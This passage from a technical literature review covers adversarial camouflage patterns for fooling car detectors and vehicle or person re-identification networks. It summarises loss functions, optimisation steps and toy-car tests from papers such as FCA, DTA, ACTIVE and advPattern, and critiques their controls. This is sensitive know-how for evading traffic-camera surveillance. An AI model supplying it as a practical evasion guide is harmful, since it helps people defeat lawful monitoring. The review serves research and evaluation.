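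For the detection experiments, the attention maps came from YOLOv4. The researchers made 15,500 CARLA pictures from 155 places, trained on 12,500 and tested on the other 3,000 with four different detectors. Correct detections fell from 92% to 73% on YOLOv5, from 82% to 66% on SSD, from 86% to 62% on Faster R-CNN and from 89% to 70% on Mask R-CNN. (These figures count a detection as correct when its box overlaps the true one by at least half. In the work of Wu and Huang, the same "0.5" is a confidence threshold, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.)

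DAS had no random or plain-colour control for detection, but a side experiment on image classifiers came close to one. Switching off the attention term left the car with almost exactly the original sticker. This sticker cut ResNet-152's accuracy from 74% to 48%, while the full method cut it to 32%. On two other classifiers the sticker raised accuracy, in one case from 41% to 50%, so an ordinary decoration can have a large effect in either direction.

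The physical test used patterns printed on paper with an office laser printer and stuck to a toy car. In 144 photographs, YOLOv5 found the bare toy every time and the patterned one 92% of the time. The effect was larger on the other three detectors, which found the bare toy in 68% to 94% of photographs and the patterned one in 44% to 56%.

### Covering the whole body

DAS decorated only the roof, bonnet and doors, and its loss had no term for a detector's box or score. *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Full-coverage Camouflage Attack, which paints the whole vehicle except the glass, tyres and lights, and attacks the outputs of YOLOv3 directly.

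For each training picture from CARLA, a segmentation network first marks which pixels belong to the car. The neural renderer draws the newly painted car from the same camera position, and the software combines the two pictures:

$$I_{adv} = m \cdot O + (1-m)\cdot I$$

$I$ is the original picture, $O$ is the rendered car, and the mask $m$ is 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere. YOLOv3 then processes the combined picture, and the designer adjusts the paint to reduce

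$$L = \alpha L_{iou} + \beta L_{obj} + \gamma L_{cls} + \mu L_{smooth}$$

$L_{iou}$ is the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, summed over the three scales at which YOLOv3 detects objects. $L_{obj}$ is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object, and $L_{cls}$ is the probability it gives to "car". $L_{smooth}$ is the same smoothness penalty as in DAS. The weights are 0.05, 1, 0.5 and 1. The paint starts as random noise, and the program goes through the training pictures five times.

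The FCA test used the same 3,000 CARLA pictures as the DAS test, with detectors that hadn't been used to design the pattern. Correct detections fell to 32% on YOLOv5, 34% on Faster R-CNN, 29% on SSD and 31% on Mask R-CNN. To measure the effect of covering more of the car, the researchers also extended DAS to the full body. The extra coverage alone lowered DAS's figures by 11 to 19 percentage points across the detectors, and FCA's other changes lowered them by a further 17 to 28. The study didn't test a random full-body pattern, so it doesn't show how much any busy paint job would have reduced detection.

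When terms were tested one at a time against YOLOv5, attacking only the box overlap succeeded 91% of the time and attacking only the object confidence 46%, even though the full formula gives object confidence twenty times as much weight. Against Faster R-CNN, the overlap term alone succeeded 56% of the time and the full formula 72%. The best single term therefore depends on the detector, and a combination is safer when the detector is unknown. Removing the smoothness penalty raised the success rate by only about one percentage point on each detector.

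These success rates make the pattern look stronger than the main results do. If the pattern had defeated 88% of YOLOv5's detections of the bare car, as the full formula's success rate implies, only about 11% of the test pictures would still have had a correct detection, compared with 32% in the main comparison. The two figures can't both come from the same count on the same pictures. The 32% figure is safer to use because it gives the lower estimate of the pattern's strength.

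Wang, Jiang and colleagues also rendered the car against a blank background from 4,320 positions, combining six distances, six camera heights and 120 directions. Success against YOLOv5 was at least 93% at the two closest distances, but fell to 69% in the worst group of views at a middle distance. Blank backgrounds make the effect of viewpoint easier to isolate, but they omit the rest of a street scene.

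Against three detectors, FCA worked about as well on a toy car as it had in simulation. They found the car in 24% to 29% of 144 photographs, but YOLOv5 found it in 65%.

### Teaching a network to repaint the game engine's car

FCA pasted a separately rendered car into a street scene, which made the shadows and reflections wrong. *DTA* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2022) returned to CARLA's own pictures and trained a neural network to repaint the cars in them. The network only has to predict what the repainted picture would look like, whereas CAMOU's clone had to predict a detector's score. The real detector then scores the repainted picture.

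To make training data, the researchers put a Toyota Camry in 75 places on one map and photographed it from eight directions, from 5 metres away and slightly above. They repeated every picture with the car in 50 random plain colours. The network learned to turn a picture of the car in one colour into CARLA's picture of the same car in another.

Internally, the network turns the original picture into four maps that describe how the scene affects paint. In outline, it computes each new pixel as

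$$x_i = (t_i - a_i + b_i)\,m_i + c_i$$

where $t_i$ is the new paint colour at that pixel and $a_i$, $b_i$, $m_i$ and $c_i$ come from the four maps. In shadow, $m_i$ can be small, so the paint has less influence. On tyres and glass it can be close to zero, leaving $c_i$ to restore what was there before. The formula contains only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so gradients are easy to compute, and the network never needs a 3D mesh.

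The attack then optimises a pattern of 16 by 16 pixels in five steps:

1. Repeat the pattern across the picture, then shift, scale and rotate it to suit the camera's viewpoint, with some random variation.
2. Cut it to the shape of the car and pass it through the trained network.
3. Put the repainted car back into its original background.
4. Run the detector and take the highest score it gives to any "car" box.
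5. Change the pattern to lower the loss, and repeat with new pictures.

The loss is the average of $-\log(1-C)$ over the views, where $C$ is the detector's highest score in each view. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.3, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a score of 0.1 gives 0.11. Views in which the detector is still confident therefore contribute most to the loss.

DTA treats the pattern as a flat sheet turned towards the camera and doesn't wrap it around each panel, so the simulated pattern can be wrong on complex shapes. Suryanto and colleagues hoped that the random shifts and rotations would make up for this. They did not try to make the pattern look natural.

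For the final test, they applied the finished pattern inside CARLA, so the game engine drew everything. They used 200 places in four other towns and 108 camera positions, combining three distances, three heights and 12 directions. This is a stricter check than FCA's because they tested the pattern with different software from that used in its design. *ACTIVE*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, likewise redrew older patterns fully in Unreal Engine before comparing them.

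### How much a random mosaic achieves

Suryanto and colleagues also rebuilt the earlier methods and added a random mosaic, which makes theirs the most useful comparison of the period. The table gives AP50 for cars, so a lower score means the car is better hidden.

| Pattern | EfficientDet-D0 | YOLOv4 | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
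| Random mosaic | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| UPC | not tested | not tested | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| DAS | not tested | not tested | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| CAMOU | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Wu and colleagues' search | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| DTA | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

In the first two columns, the computed patterns targeted the named detector and were tested on the Camry. The last three columns test transfer on a different car, an Audi TT. For those tests, CAMOU, the search method and DTA used patterns designed on EfficientDet-D0, while UPC and DAS kept the targets from their original papers.

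Random colours account for roughly half of DTA's effect in every column, from 43% of the drop on YOLOv4 to 57% on EfficientDet-D0. In Wu and colleagues' own experiment, the share was about two thirds. A study that compares an adversarial pattern only with normal paint can therefore greatly overstate how much computing the pattern contributes.

The benefit of gradients also varied. DTA beat the search method by 12 AP50 points on EfficientDet-D0 but by only one on YOLOv4, even though only DTA had access to the detector's internals. The 16-by-16 mosaic that both methods use may partly explain the small gap on YOLOv4, since a better way of choosing colours can't help much if no arrangement of so few blocks works well.

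UPC and DAS did worse than random colours on all three detectors, and DAS slightly raised the score on Mask R-CNN. According to the supplement to *DTA* (2022), the researchers took UPC and DAS patches made for other settings and placed them on the bonnet, doors, roof and back, while the random mosaic covered the entire painted surface. The comparison therefore mixes the quality of a pattern with the area it covers, and doesn't prove that the calculations behind UPC and DAS were useless. FCA's full-body version of DAS had already shown that area matters.

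The controls still lacked an ordinary wrap. The published comparison used only the normal paint and the random mosaic as controls. DTA's training pictures included the Camry in 50 plain colours, so testing whether some of them also lowered AP50 would have taken little extra work. Testing the loud commercial graphics seen on delivery vans would have shown whether sharp, colourful shapes are enough by themselves to lower it.

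### From the simulator to toy cars

CAMOU and the search by Wu and colleagues were tested only in simulation. DAS and FCA were also tested with paper on toy cars, and UPC was tested on two real cars from a limited set of angles. DTA's physical test used two 3D-printed Tesla Model 3s at one-tenth scale, one in normal colours and one with a pattern designed on EfficientDet-D0. The researchers photographed both from eight directions in ten indoor and outdoor places. On EfficientDet-D0, AP50 fell from 0.94 to 0.34, the same final value as in simulation. On YOLOv4, it fell from 0.96 to 0.61.

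The close agreement on EfficientDet-D0 is encouraging for the simulator, but it rests on one printed pattern and about 80 photographs of each model, all from a similar distance and height. Random colours had produced about half the effect in CARLA, but the toy test had no third model with a random mosaic, so it can't show how much of the computed pattern's additional effect survived printing.

Results with toy cars also varied considerably between laboratories. YOLOv5 detected a toy car with a CAMOU pattern in 99% of photographs in the DAS paper, but in only 72% in the FCA paper. Faster R-CNN detected bare toy cars in 68% of photographs in the DAS paper and 89% in the FCA paper. The toys, printing and backgrounds all differed, and with 144 photographs per pattern, such details can affect detection rates more than the choice of method does.

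Tests on small models leave out much of what affects a full-size car. Paper doesn't shine like vinyl, and a toy in a still photograph has no motion blur. Huang and colleagues had already found in tests on people that blur, poor light, greater distance and steeper viewing angles all weakened the patterns. A toy photographed up close may fill as much of the picture as a real car further away, but photographing it doesn't test whether a wrap can be installed over door gaps or its colours kept accurate across several square metres.

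The detectors are also old by 2026 standards. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, SSD from 2016 and Mask R-CNN from 2017, and YOLOv5 was the newest model in any of these tests. All were general-purpose models trained on everyday photographs, in which mosaic-covered cars are rare. Wu and colleagues suggested that adding cars with random patterns to the training data might make a detector harder to fool, but they did not test this. A traffic camera operator could do this without knowing which pattern a driver had chosen.

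Most of the scores also combine misclassified cars with missed ones. None of the six studies tested whether a second camera could recognise the patterned car.

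## From 2019: attacks on matching a car across cameras

A pattern defeats a detector by lowering one score in one picture. Re-ID compares two pictures, and the pattern may appear in only one of them, because the other may have been taken before the owner applied it. The pattern has to move the car's embedding far enough from those of its other pictures that pictures of different cars are closer to it.

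Re-ID also has no fixed class to attack. Wang (2020) explains in *Transferable Controllable and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification* that the number of possible identities is unlimited and the person in a query usually belongs to no category in the database, so the system has to rank images rather than classify them. This is also true of vehicle re-ID.

*Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of making faint changes to pictures of pedestrians. Attacking the classifier used to train the network lowered mAP from 77.5% to 52.9%. Attacking the distances between embeddings directly, which is called a metric attack, lowered it to 0.4%. A picture changed by the classifier attack can cross the boundary between two identities and still lie close to the pictures it started beside.

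### Moving an embedding

Let $f(x)$ be the embedding of picture $x$, scaled to length 1, and let

$$d(x,y) = \lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two embeddings. For evasion, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that moves the altered picture away from another picture $y$ of the same car:

$$\max_{\delta}\; d(x+\delta,\,y)$$

For impersonation, the attacker moves it towards a picture $t$ of a chosen other car:

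$$\min_{\delta}\; d(x+\delta,\,t)$$

In both cases a limit on $\delta$ keeps the change small.

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, so that each is a point on a circle. Camera A's picture of the silver hatchback lies at 0°, camera B's picture of it at 30°, and a picture of another car at −70°. An investigator searches with camera A's picture.

| Change | Distance to the hatchback at B | Distance to the other car | Top result |
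|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 1.32 | Hatchback |
| B's picture moves to 60° | 1.00 | 1.32 | Hatchback |
| B's picture moves to 80° | 1.65 | 1.32 | Other car |
| Both hatchback pictures move by 50° | 0.27 | 3.00 | Hatchback |

In the second row, the distance nearly quadruples but the ranking stays the same. The last row shows what might happen if both cameras film the car after the wrap and the pattern moves every picture of it in the same direction. The new pictures would no longer match older ones, but they would be as close together as before.

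Impersonation doesn't guarantee evasion either. If B's picture moves to −60°, its distance to the other car is 0.03, so a search for that car would return the hatchback. But its distance to camera A's picture is 1.00, still less than 1.32, so a search for the hatchback would also return B's picture. At −100°, the attack achieves both impersonation and evasion. Attackers who want both therefore combine the two objectives.

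To find $\delta$, Bai and colleagues computed how each pixel affects the distance, changed every pixel by one small step in the direction that helped the attack, and repeated this about six times. No pixel could change by more than 5 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. In one example, a query's similarity to a picture of the same person fell from 0.829 to 0.105, while its similarity to a picture of someone else rose from 0.120 to 0.803.

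The changes worked less well on networks they weren't computed for. Five other models scored 68% to 83% mAP on clean pictures and 24% to 44% on the altered ones. Changing only the distance formula also weakened the attack. When Bai and colleagues retrained the original network on altered pictures, it scored 74.1% on the pictures that had reduced it to 0.4%. But those pictures had been computed against the old network, so the result doesn't show how well the retrained one would resist an attack computed against it.

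### Digital attacks on vehicle re-ID

In *Adversarial Attacks on Vehicle Re-Identification*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2021) compared several metric attacks on baselineNet, a vehicle re-ID network, using the VeRi-776 dataset. They also proposed their own, the Average Furthest-Negative Attack, and reported that it gave better results in less time.

The name resembles that of an earlier attack on person re-ID. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025) describes two attacks from 2020. The Self-Metric Attack pushes an altered picture's embedding away from that of the original. The Furthest-Negative Attack pulls it towards the embeddings of the most distant pictures of other identities. Judging by the "average" in its name, the newer attack seems to aim at an average over such distant pictures.

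These attacks change pixels in an image file after the camera has taken the picture. The test portion of VeRi-776 holds 11,579 pictures of 200 vehicles, according to *Cross Domain Knowledge Learning with Dual-branch Adversarial Network for Vehicle Re-identification* (2019), and a digital attacker can compute a new change for each one. Someone able to edit a police database could do this, but a driver has only one printed pattern for all cameras. The work of Yu and colleagues therefore supports the claim that vehicle embeddings are open to attack, but not that paint or vinyl can alter them.

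### Printed patterns on clothes

The nearest physical evidence comes from attacks on re-identifying people. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *advPattern*, printed computed patterns and attached them to clothes. They had full access to the re-ID models and assumed the attacker could first take photographs from the surveillance cameras' positions.

A bold print, like a one-off wrap, could make a car easier to match. But cameras differ in angle, light and colour balance, so the network receives somewhat different pixels from each one. The method searches for a print on which these small differences greatly change the embedding.

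In each round, the software takes two pictures of the wearer from one camera, $x$ and $x^{+}$, and one from another camera, $x^{-}$. It adds the pattern to all three in the right perspective and adjusts it to reduce

$$\mathrm{sim}(x,x^{-}) - \beta\,\mathrm{sim}(x,x^{+})$$

where sim is the similarity of two embeddings and $\beta$ is a weight. The first term drives pictures from different cameras apart. The second keeps pictures from the same camera together, which has a cost for the wearer, since two visits to one camera remain easy to link. To prepare the pattern for printing, the researchers also penalised abrupt colour changes, excluded colours that print badly, and varied the blur and brightness of the pictures at random.

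For impersonation they added a term that pulls the wearer's pictures towards those of a target person.

The physical test used five people at 14 positions, about 4 to 10 metres from the camera. For each query, the gallery included 12 pictures from other cameras of the wearer with the pattern on. Rank-1 accuracy was 27.1%, compared with 87.9% for the same model on the researchers' full dataset of 30 people. The impersonation patterns, tested on a second model, made the wearer match the target at rank 1 in 47.1% of queries.

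The 87.9% comes from a different test than the other evasion figures. At each of the 14 positions, the rank-1 score and the reported drop add up to 100%, so the model apparently matched all five people every time without the pattern. The 14 scores average 25.7%, not 27.1%. They range from 0% at four positions to 80% at one, and each is a multiple of 20%, as would happen if each of the five people either always matched or never did at a given position. The 100 queries per position therefore provide much less evidence than 100 independent queries would.

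The printed patterns also changed the embeddings much less than digital ones. When the researchers added patterns to the image files, average similarity between pictures of the wearer fell from 0.88 to 0.48, and rank-1 accuracy fell to 4.2%. With printed patterns, similarity fell only from about 0.84 to 0.69. That was often enough for pictures of other people to rank higher, but the wearer might have ranked first again among fewer candidates, such as those left when a camera network uses travel times to rule out most of the gallery.

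Wang, Zheng and colleagues did not test clothes with an ordinary bold print, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from computing the pattern. The test also did not measure whether the wearer could be matched to pictures taken before the pattern was worn.

### From a shirt to a car

Parts of this method would be easier to apply to a car. Ben Mabrouk and colleagues point out that vehicles are rigid, unlike faces or animals, whose appearance varies with expression and pose. Because a car door doesn't crease like a shirt, a designer with a 3D model can predict where each part of a pattern will appear in a given camera's view.

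A car's front and rear are also rarely visible in the same picture. An owner could give them unrelated colours and designs, which would remove most of what front and rear pictures normally share. This needs no computed pattern, and re-ID models already do badly when the views differ. It is harder to prevent a match between two pictures of the same side, because the lamps, wheels and glass stay the same and the pattern would have to exploit differences in angle and light, as *advPattern* does.

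Gloss makes the outcome less predictable. Reflections of the sky or a street lamp cover parts of the pattern and shift as the car moves. They might increase the differences between cameras that the method relies on, or wash out the colours that produce the effect. A designer would have to account for them, but some recent work on vehicle detectors still leaves them out. Fang and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that their image-editing method doesn't explicitly model material properties or changes in viewpoint.

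The number of cameras may be a bigger obstacle. The *advPattern* dataset came from three cameras, which form three pairs. *VERI-Wild* (Lou, 2019) describes a real surveillance system with 174 cameras, or 15,051 pairs, across more than 200 square kilometres. A driver can't photograph the car from every camera's position, so the designer would have to simulate typical cameras and hope that the effect carries over to the real ones. It might also be impossible for a single pattern to make the car look different to the two cameras in every pair, though a driver who uses only a few roads wouldn't need that.

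### Transfer between person re-ID models

*advPattern* left black-box attacks to future work. Later studies of transfer mostly use digital changes to pictures of people, and they distinguish several things an attacker may not know. The target may have a different network design or different training pictures, and it may run on cameras unlike those that supplied the training pictures.

*Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested all three. Its method, MTGA, trains a network to produce the changes. It simulates transfer during training by repeatedly computing an attack on one model and dataset and checking it on another. The same group's *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AP-Attack, which uses CLIP,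 a model trained on pictures and their captions, to disrupt the picture's information about separate attributes such as hairstyle, shoes and bags. The table gives average mAP over eight models that neither method had used in training.

| What was unfamiliar to the attacker | Clean pictures | MTGA | AP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network design | 65.0% | 7.7% | 6.9% |
| Network design and training data | 76.7% | 23.3% | 21.2% |
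| Both, with query pictures from a third dataset | 38.0% | 18.5% | not tested |

MTGA removed 88% of the original mAP in the first row, 70% in the second and 51% in the third. The third row is closest to the situation of someone facing a commercial ALPR. The models also did poorly on clean pictures in that row, so the attack only partly explains their low scores after it. The averages also hide differences between models. In the second row, AP-Attack left one model at 6.1% and TransReID at 38.0%.

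Patches are closer to something an attacker could print. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, pasted computed patches into pictures of pedestrians and included a random patch as a control. On a model they hadn't used to design the patches, mAP was 72% without a patch, 68% with the random one and 0.4% with the computed one. The computed pattern therefore accounted for nearly all of the effect, whereas in the tests of car detectors, random mosaics achieved about half.

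That near-total transfer is probably a best case, because both models were trained on the same dataset and the patches were never printed. Making the patch three times smaller weakened the attack, raising mAP from 0.3% to as much as 60%. A patch constrained to look natural left the unfamiliar model at 43% mAP, with a correct top result for 87% of queries.

Researchers have also continued to develop physical attacks on systems that recognise or track people. *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification* (2024) attacks matching between visible-light and infrared images, both of which licence plate cameras also record. *PapMOT* (2025) attacks software that follows several pedestrians through a video, and leaves driving scenes to future work.

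### The missing test on vehicles

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a physical attack on vehicle re-ID, even one tested on a toy car. It is therefore unknown whether a printed pattern can stop camera networks from matching a real car.

A valid test would use several cars of the same make, model and colour. Researchers would film each one bare and in four wraps covering the same panels: a plain wrap, a random pattern, a loud commercial design and the computed pattern. They would score matches between images taken before and after wrapping separately from matches between images both taken after wrapping, and split both sets of scores by which side of the car the camera saw.

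| Pictures compared | Same side of the car | Different sides |
|---|---|---|
| One before the wrap, one after | Whether lamps, wheels and stickers are enough for a match | Whether body shape is enough |
| Both after the wrap | Whether the pattern itself makes matching easier | Whether shared colours link the two sides |

The *advPattern* test covered only people who wore the pattern in both pictures, while a typical digital test alters one picture of each pair.

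The gallery should be realistic. If a query's true match is closer than 99.9% of the other pictures, about one picture ranks above it in a gallery of 1,000, and about 400 do in a gallery the size of VERI-Wild, which has more than 400,000. A large gallery can make a weak pattern look strong, so researchers should also report results after using time and place to narrow the list. The gallery should also include other cars with unusual wraps. If the test car is the only colourful one, a model could match it by its colours alone.

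The models should include some with different designs and training data from the one used to compute the pattern, and the cameras should be in positions the designer never photographed from. Researchers should also record when the detector misses the car. The re-ID model then has no picture to match, so counting the miss as a matching failure would attribute the wrong effect to the pattern. The number of cars matters more than the number of pictures, because a thousand frames of one wrapped hatchback show how well that wrap works on that car, and results may differ for another car with another pattern.

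## 2023 to 2026: patterns meant to fool detectors they were not designed on

Drivers can't inspect the detector in a commercial camera, so transfer to other detectors has been a main goal of this research since 2023. Papers now often test one pattern on six or more detectors. Results have improved considerably, but most of the test detectors are similar to the one used to design the pattern.

### Why a pattern can fail on another detector

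Suppose a designer changes the paint slightly to lower detector A's score. Detector B's score changes too. The size of that change depends on the two gradients, $g_A$ and $g_B$, which list how each score responds to a change at every point of the texture. For a small step of size $\eta$ against A's gradient,

$$\Delta s_B \approx -\eta\, g_A\cdot g_B = -\eta\,\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert\cos\theta$$

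where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. If they point the same way, $\cos\theta$ is 1 and the step works against both detectors. If $\cos\theta$ is 0, the step does almost nothing to B, and if it is negative, B finds the car more easily. After thousands of such steps the pattern fits A's weaknesses closely, and it works on B only as far as B shares them.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this cosine for pairs of detectors and compared patterns in simulation. Patterns designed on a single detector had some effect on that detector and its close relatives, but lost most of it on dissimilar ones. More realistic rendering, the approach of RAUCA (2024) and of Gaussian-splatting methods such as *R-PGA* (2026), did not solve this problem by itself. A pattern designed with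 Liu and colleagues' own improved renderer, but on only one detector, still did poorly on ConvNeXt and RTMDet, whose architectures are very different.

Some methods design a pattern on several detectors at once so that it will fool others too, but the detectors' gradients can cancel out. *TACO* (2024), a method for trucks, adds up the gradients of several YOLO models. When Liu and colleagues gave it a more varied set of detectors, its patterns transferred less well than those of a method that used only one. Because gradients from two detectors may align on the roof but conflict on the door, Liu and colleagues divide the texture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and adjust the gradients separately in each. They make the gradients perpendicular and equally strong, so that none cancels or outweighs another. Their method then gives more weight to detectors that still find the car.

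Detectors can also share weaknesses because they were trained on the same photographs. Most detectors in these studies were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday pictures. A car covered in graffiti is probably unfamiliar to all of them, so a pattern that works by looking strange could fool every one. A camera company may train its detector on its own traffic pictures, taken from its cameras' heights and angles. Success on six COCO detectors is therefore weaker evidence about a commercial camera than success on six detectors trained on different data would be. Digital attacks on person re-ID also transferred less well when the training data was unfamiliar.

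### ACTIVE: one pattern for any vehicle

FCA's pattern was fitted to the unfolded surface of one car model, and DTA treated its pattern as a flat sheet facing the camera. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, replaced both approaches with triplanar mapping, a computer-graphics technique that projects a repeating tile onto an object from three directions:

1. Use the simulator's depth image to work out where each visible point of the car lies in space.
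2. Work out which way the surface faces at that point.
3. Choose the closest of three projection directions: from above for the roof, from the side for a door, or from the front for a bumper.
4. Ignore the coordinate along that direction, and use the other two to look up a colour in the tile.

If the tile is one metre wide, a point on a door 2.3 metres along the car and 0.7 metres above the ground takes its colour from the point 30% across the tile and 70% up. A point in the same position on the side of a bus gets the same colour. The designer can therefore optimise one tile on several vehicles at once, and Suryanto and colleagues used five cars. Their tile was 64 pixels square, compared with 16 for DTA, which allowed shapes more like graffiti than a mosaic.

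As in DTA, a neural network repaints the car in CARLA's pictures. According to the supplement to *ACTIVE*, two of the four maps in the DTA formula proved unnecessary, which leaves $x_i = t_i m_i + c_i$. Training also needed only nine paint colours instead of 50 and took 3.7 hours instead of 20.4, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The main term of the loss is

$$L_{atk} = -\log\Big(1-\max_{b,k}\; p_{b,k}\,o_b\Big)$$

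where $b$ runs over the detector's boxes that overlap the true box by more than half, and $k$ over every class the detector knows. $p_{b,k}$ is the probability of class $k$, and $o_b$ is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object. DTA's loss used only the "car" score, so a pattern could do well by turning the car into a boat. This one stays high until every class has a low score. Two smaller terms favour smooth colour and pull the paint towards the commonest colours in the background.

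Most of the improvement came from parts of the method other than the new loss. In the simplest set-up, AP50 on YOLOv3 was 0.60 with either DTA's loss or the new one. Adding triplanar mapping and random changes in scale, position, brightness and contrast lowered it to 0.25 with DTA's loss and 0.22 with the new one. However, AP50 for cars counts a relabelled car as missed, so it can't show whether the new loss removes boxes that DTA would only have relabelled.

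### ACTIVE's tests on 15 models

Suryanto and colleagues tested their pattern on 12 detectors and three segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The table shows AP50 for one group of detectors, averaged over five cars not used to design the pattern. Only YOLOv3 was white-box. Deformable DETR and PVT are transformers, a newer type of network that relates parts of an image to one another.

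| Pattern | YOLOv3 | YOLOv7 | Dynamic R-CNN | Sparse R-CNN | Deformable DETR | PVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Random colours | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Simple camouflage | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| DTA | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| ACTIVE | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

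ACTIVE had the lowest score in every column, and its black-box results are much better than those of the first generation. But a simple, unoptimised camouflage pattern produced 40% of ACTIVE's drop on YOLOv3 and 45% to 57% on the other five detectors. Optimisation therefore accounted for a smaller share of ACTIVE's drop on the detectors it had to transfer to.

The YOLOv7 result is better evidence than the Deformable DETR result that the computed pattern itself transfers. Random colours barely changed YOLOv7's AP50, while ACTIVE cut it by more than half. Deformable DETR's AP50 fell further under ACTIVE than the white-box detector's did, but random colours alone cut it from 0.84 to 0.48, so any unusual paint seems to impair this detector.

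All 12 detectors were trained on COCO, and four of them used ResNet-50, a standard network for extracting image features. The segmentation tests help show the effect of training data because they include two versions of one model, MaX-DeepLab-L, one trained on COCO and the other on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. With normal paint, each version labelled about 90% of the car's pixels correctly. ACTIVE cut this to 23% for the COCO version and 17% for the Cityscapes version. The simple camouflage also worked better on the Cityscapes version, cutting its accuracy to 50%, compared with 64% for the COCO version. The test covers only one architecture, but it suggests that transfer does not depend entirely on shared training images.

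For a physical test, the researchers 3D-printed two Tesla Model 3s at one-tenth scale, one normal and one with the version of the pattern that had worked best on YOLOv3. They took 240 photographs of each in five places.

| Detector | Year of publication | Normal paint, AP50 | ACTIVE, AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (white-box) | 2018 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2018 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 2020 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
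| YOLOX-L | 2021 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| YOLOv7 | 2022 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

The effect persisted when the pattern was printed, but it was much weaker on the newest black-box detectors. As with DTA, the tests did not include a toy car with random colours or ordinary camouflage for comparison.

### Conflicting views and missing gradients

The methods published in 2025 mostly kept this basic procedure and tried to improve the optimisation. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* dealt with two problems. The first arises when the car is far from the camera and fills few pixels. The renderer then reads colours from only a few points of the texture, so most points get no gradient and the optimiser changes isolated specks instead of whole areas. To address this, the researchers copied each gradient to neighbouring points that had none, up to a fixed distance away.

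The second problem is that different views can call for opposite changes. The method sorts the views so that the one in which the detector is most successful comes first. It then removes from each later gradient whatever overlaps with the earlier ones:

$$g_i^{\perp} = g_i - \sum_{j<i}\frac{g_i\cdot g_j^{\perp}}{\lVert g_j^{\perp}\rVert^2}\,g_j^{\perp}$$

The update is the average of the results. Suppose the texture has only two values, the hardest view has gradient $(2, 0)$ and an easier one has $(-1, 1)$. A plain average gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. The formula changes the second gradient to $(0, 1)$, which makes the average $(1, 0.5)$ and doubles the progress on the hardest view. But this update slightly undoes earlier progress on the easier view, whose score the plain average would have left unchanged. The method therefore favours the harder view when gradients conflict, and relies on later rounds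 to recover the loss on the easier one.

Both changes helped against unfamiliar detectors, though neither was aimed specifically at them. On Faster R-CNN, which was black-box, AP50 was 0.41 without them, 0.18 with the copied gradients, 0.32 with the sorted ones and 0.15 with both. On YOLOv3, the white-box detector, using both lowered AP50 from 0.12 to 0.02. Copying gradients makes larger areas change together, and these larger shapes may affect more detectors than fine detail does, though the study did not test that explanation.

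Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion*, handled the conflict between views differently. Their method, GRAC, computes a gradient for each view in a batch and starts by weighting them equally. It applies the weighted sum to the texture as a trial, checks the loss in every view and adjusts the weights. After several trials, it makes the actual update to the texture. The paper's supplement shows the loss falling more slowly at first than when the texture changes after every view, but ending lower.

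The supplement also gives recall. Averaged over five kinds of light and weather, the detector found a normal car 89% of the time, a car with RAUCA's pattern 19% of the time, and a car with GRAC's pattern 6% of the time. At noon, it found the car with GRAC's pattern 14% of the time.

### PhyCamo and uneven transfer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *PhyCamo*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, looked for the cause of poor transfer in the loss. Most earlier losses used only a detector's final boxes and scores. PhyCamo also attacks the embedding, which here is the detector's internal description of the image. Let $z$ be the embedding of a picture with the patterned car, $z_{bare}$ that of the same picture with a normal car, and $z_{empty}$ that of the same road without a car. The aim is to minimise

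$$L_{emb} = e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z,\,z_{bare})/\tau} - e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z,\,z_{empty})/\tau}$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts. This contrastive learning makes the picture look, inside the network, more like an empty road. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would do the reverse if minimised and is presumably a misprint.) To avoid fitting quirks of one network, the method applies random changes to each picture and reverses them on the embedding, so that effects that depend on an exact arrangement of pixels tend to average out. An AI image generator also fills in extra background around shrunken pictures to imitate a more distant camera.

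The table compares the three 2025 methods and ACTIVE on one detector used for design and one that was unfamiliar.

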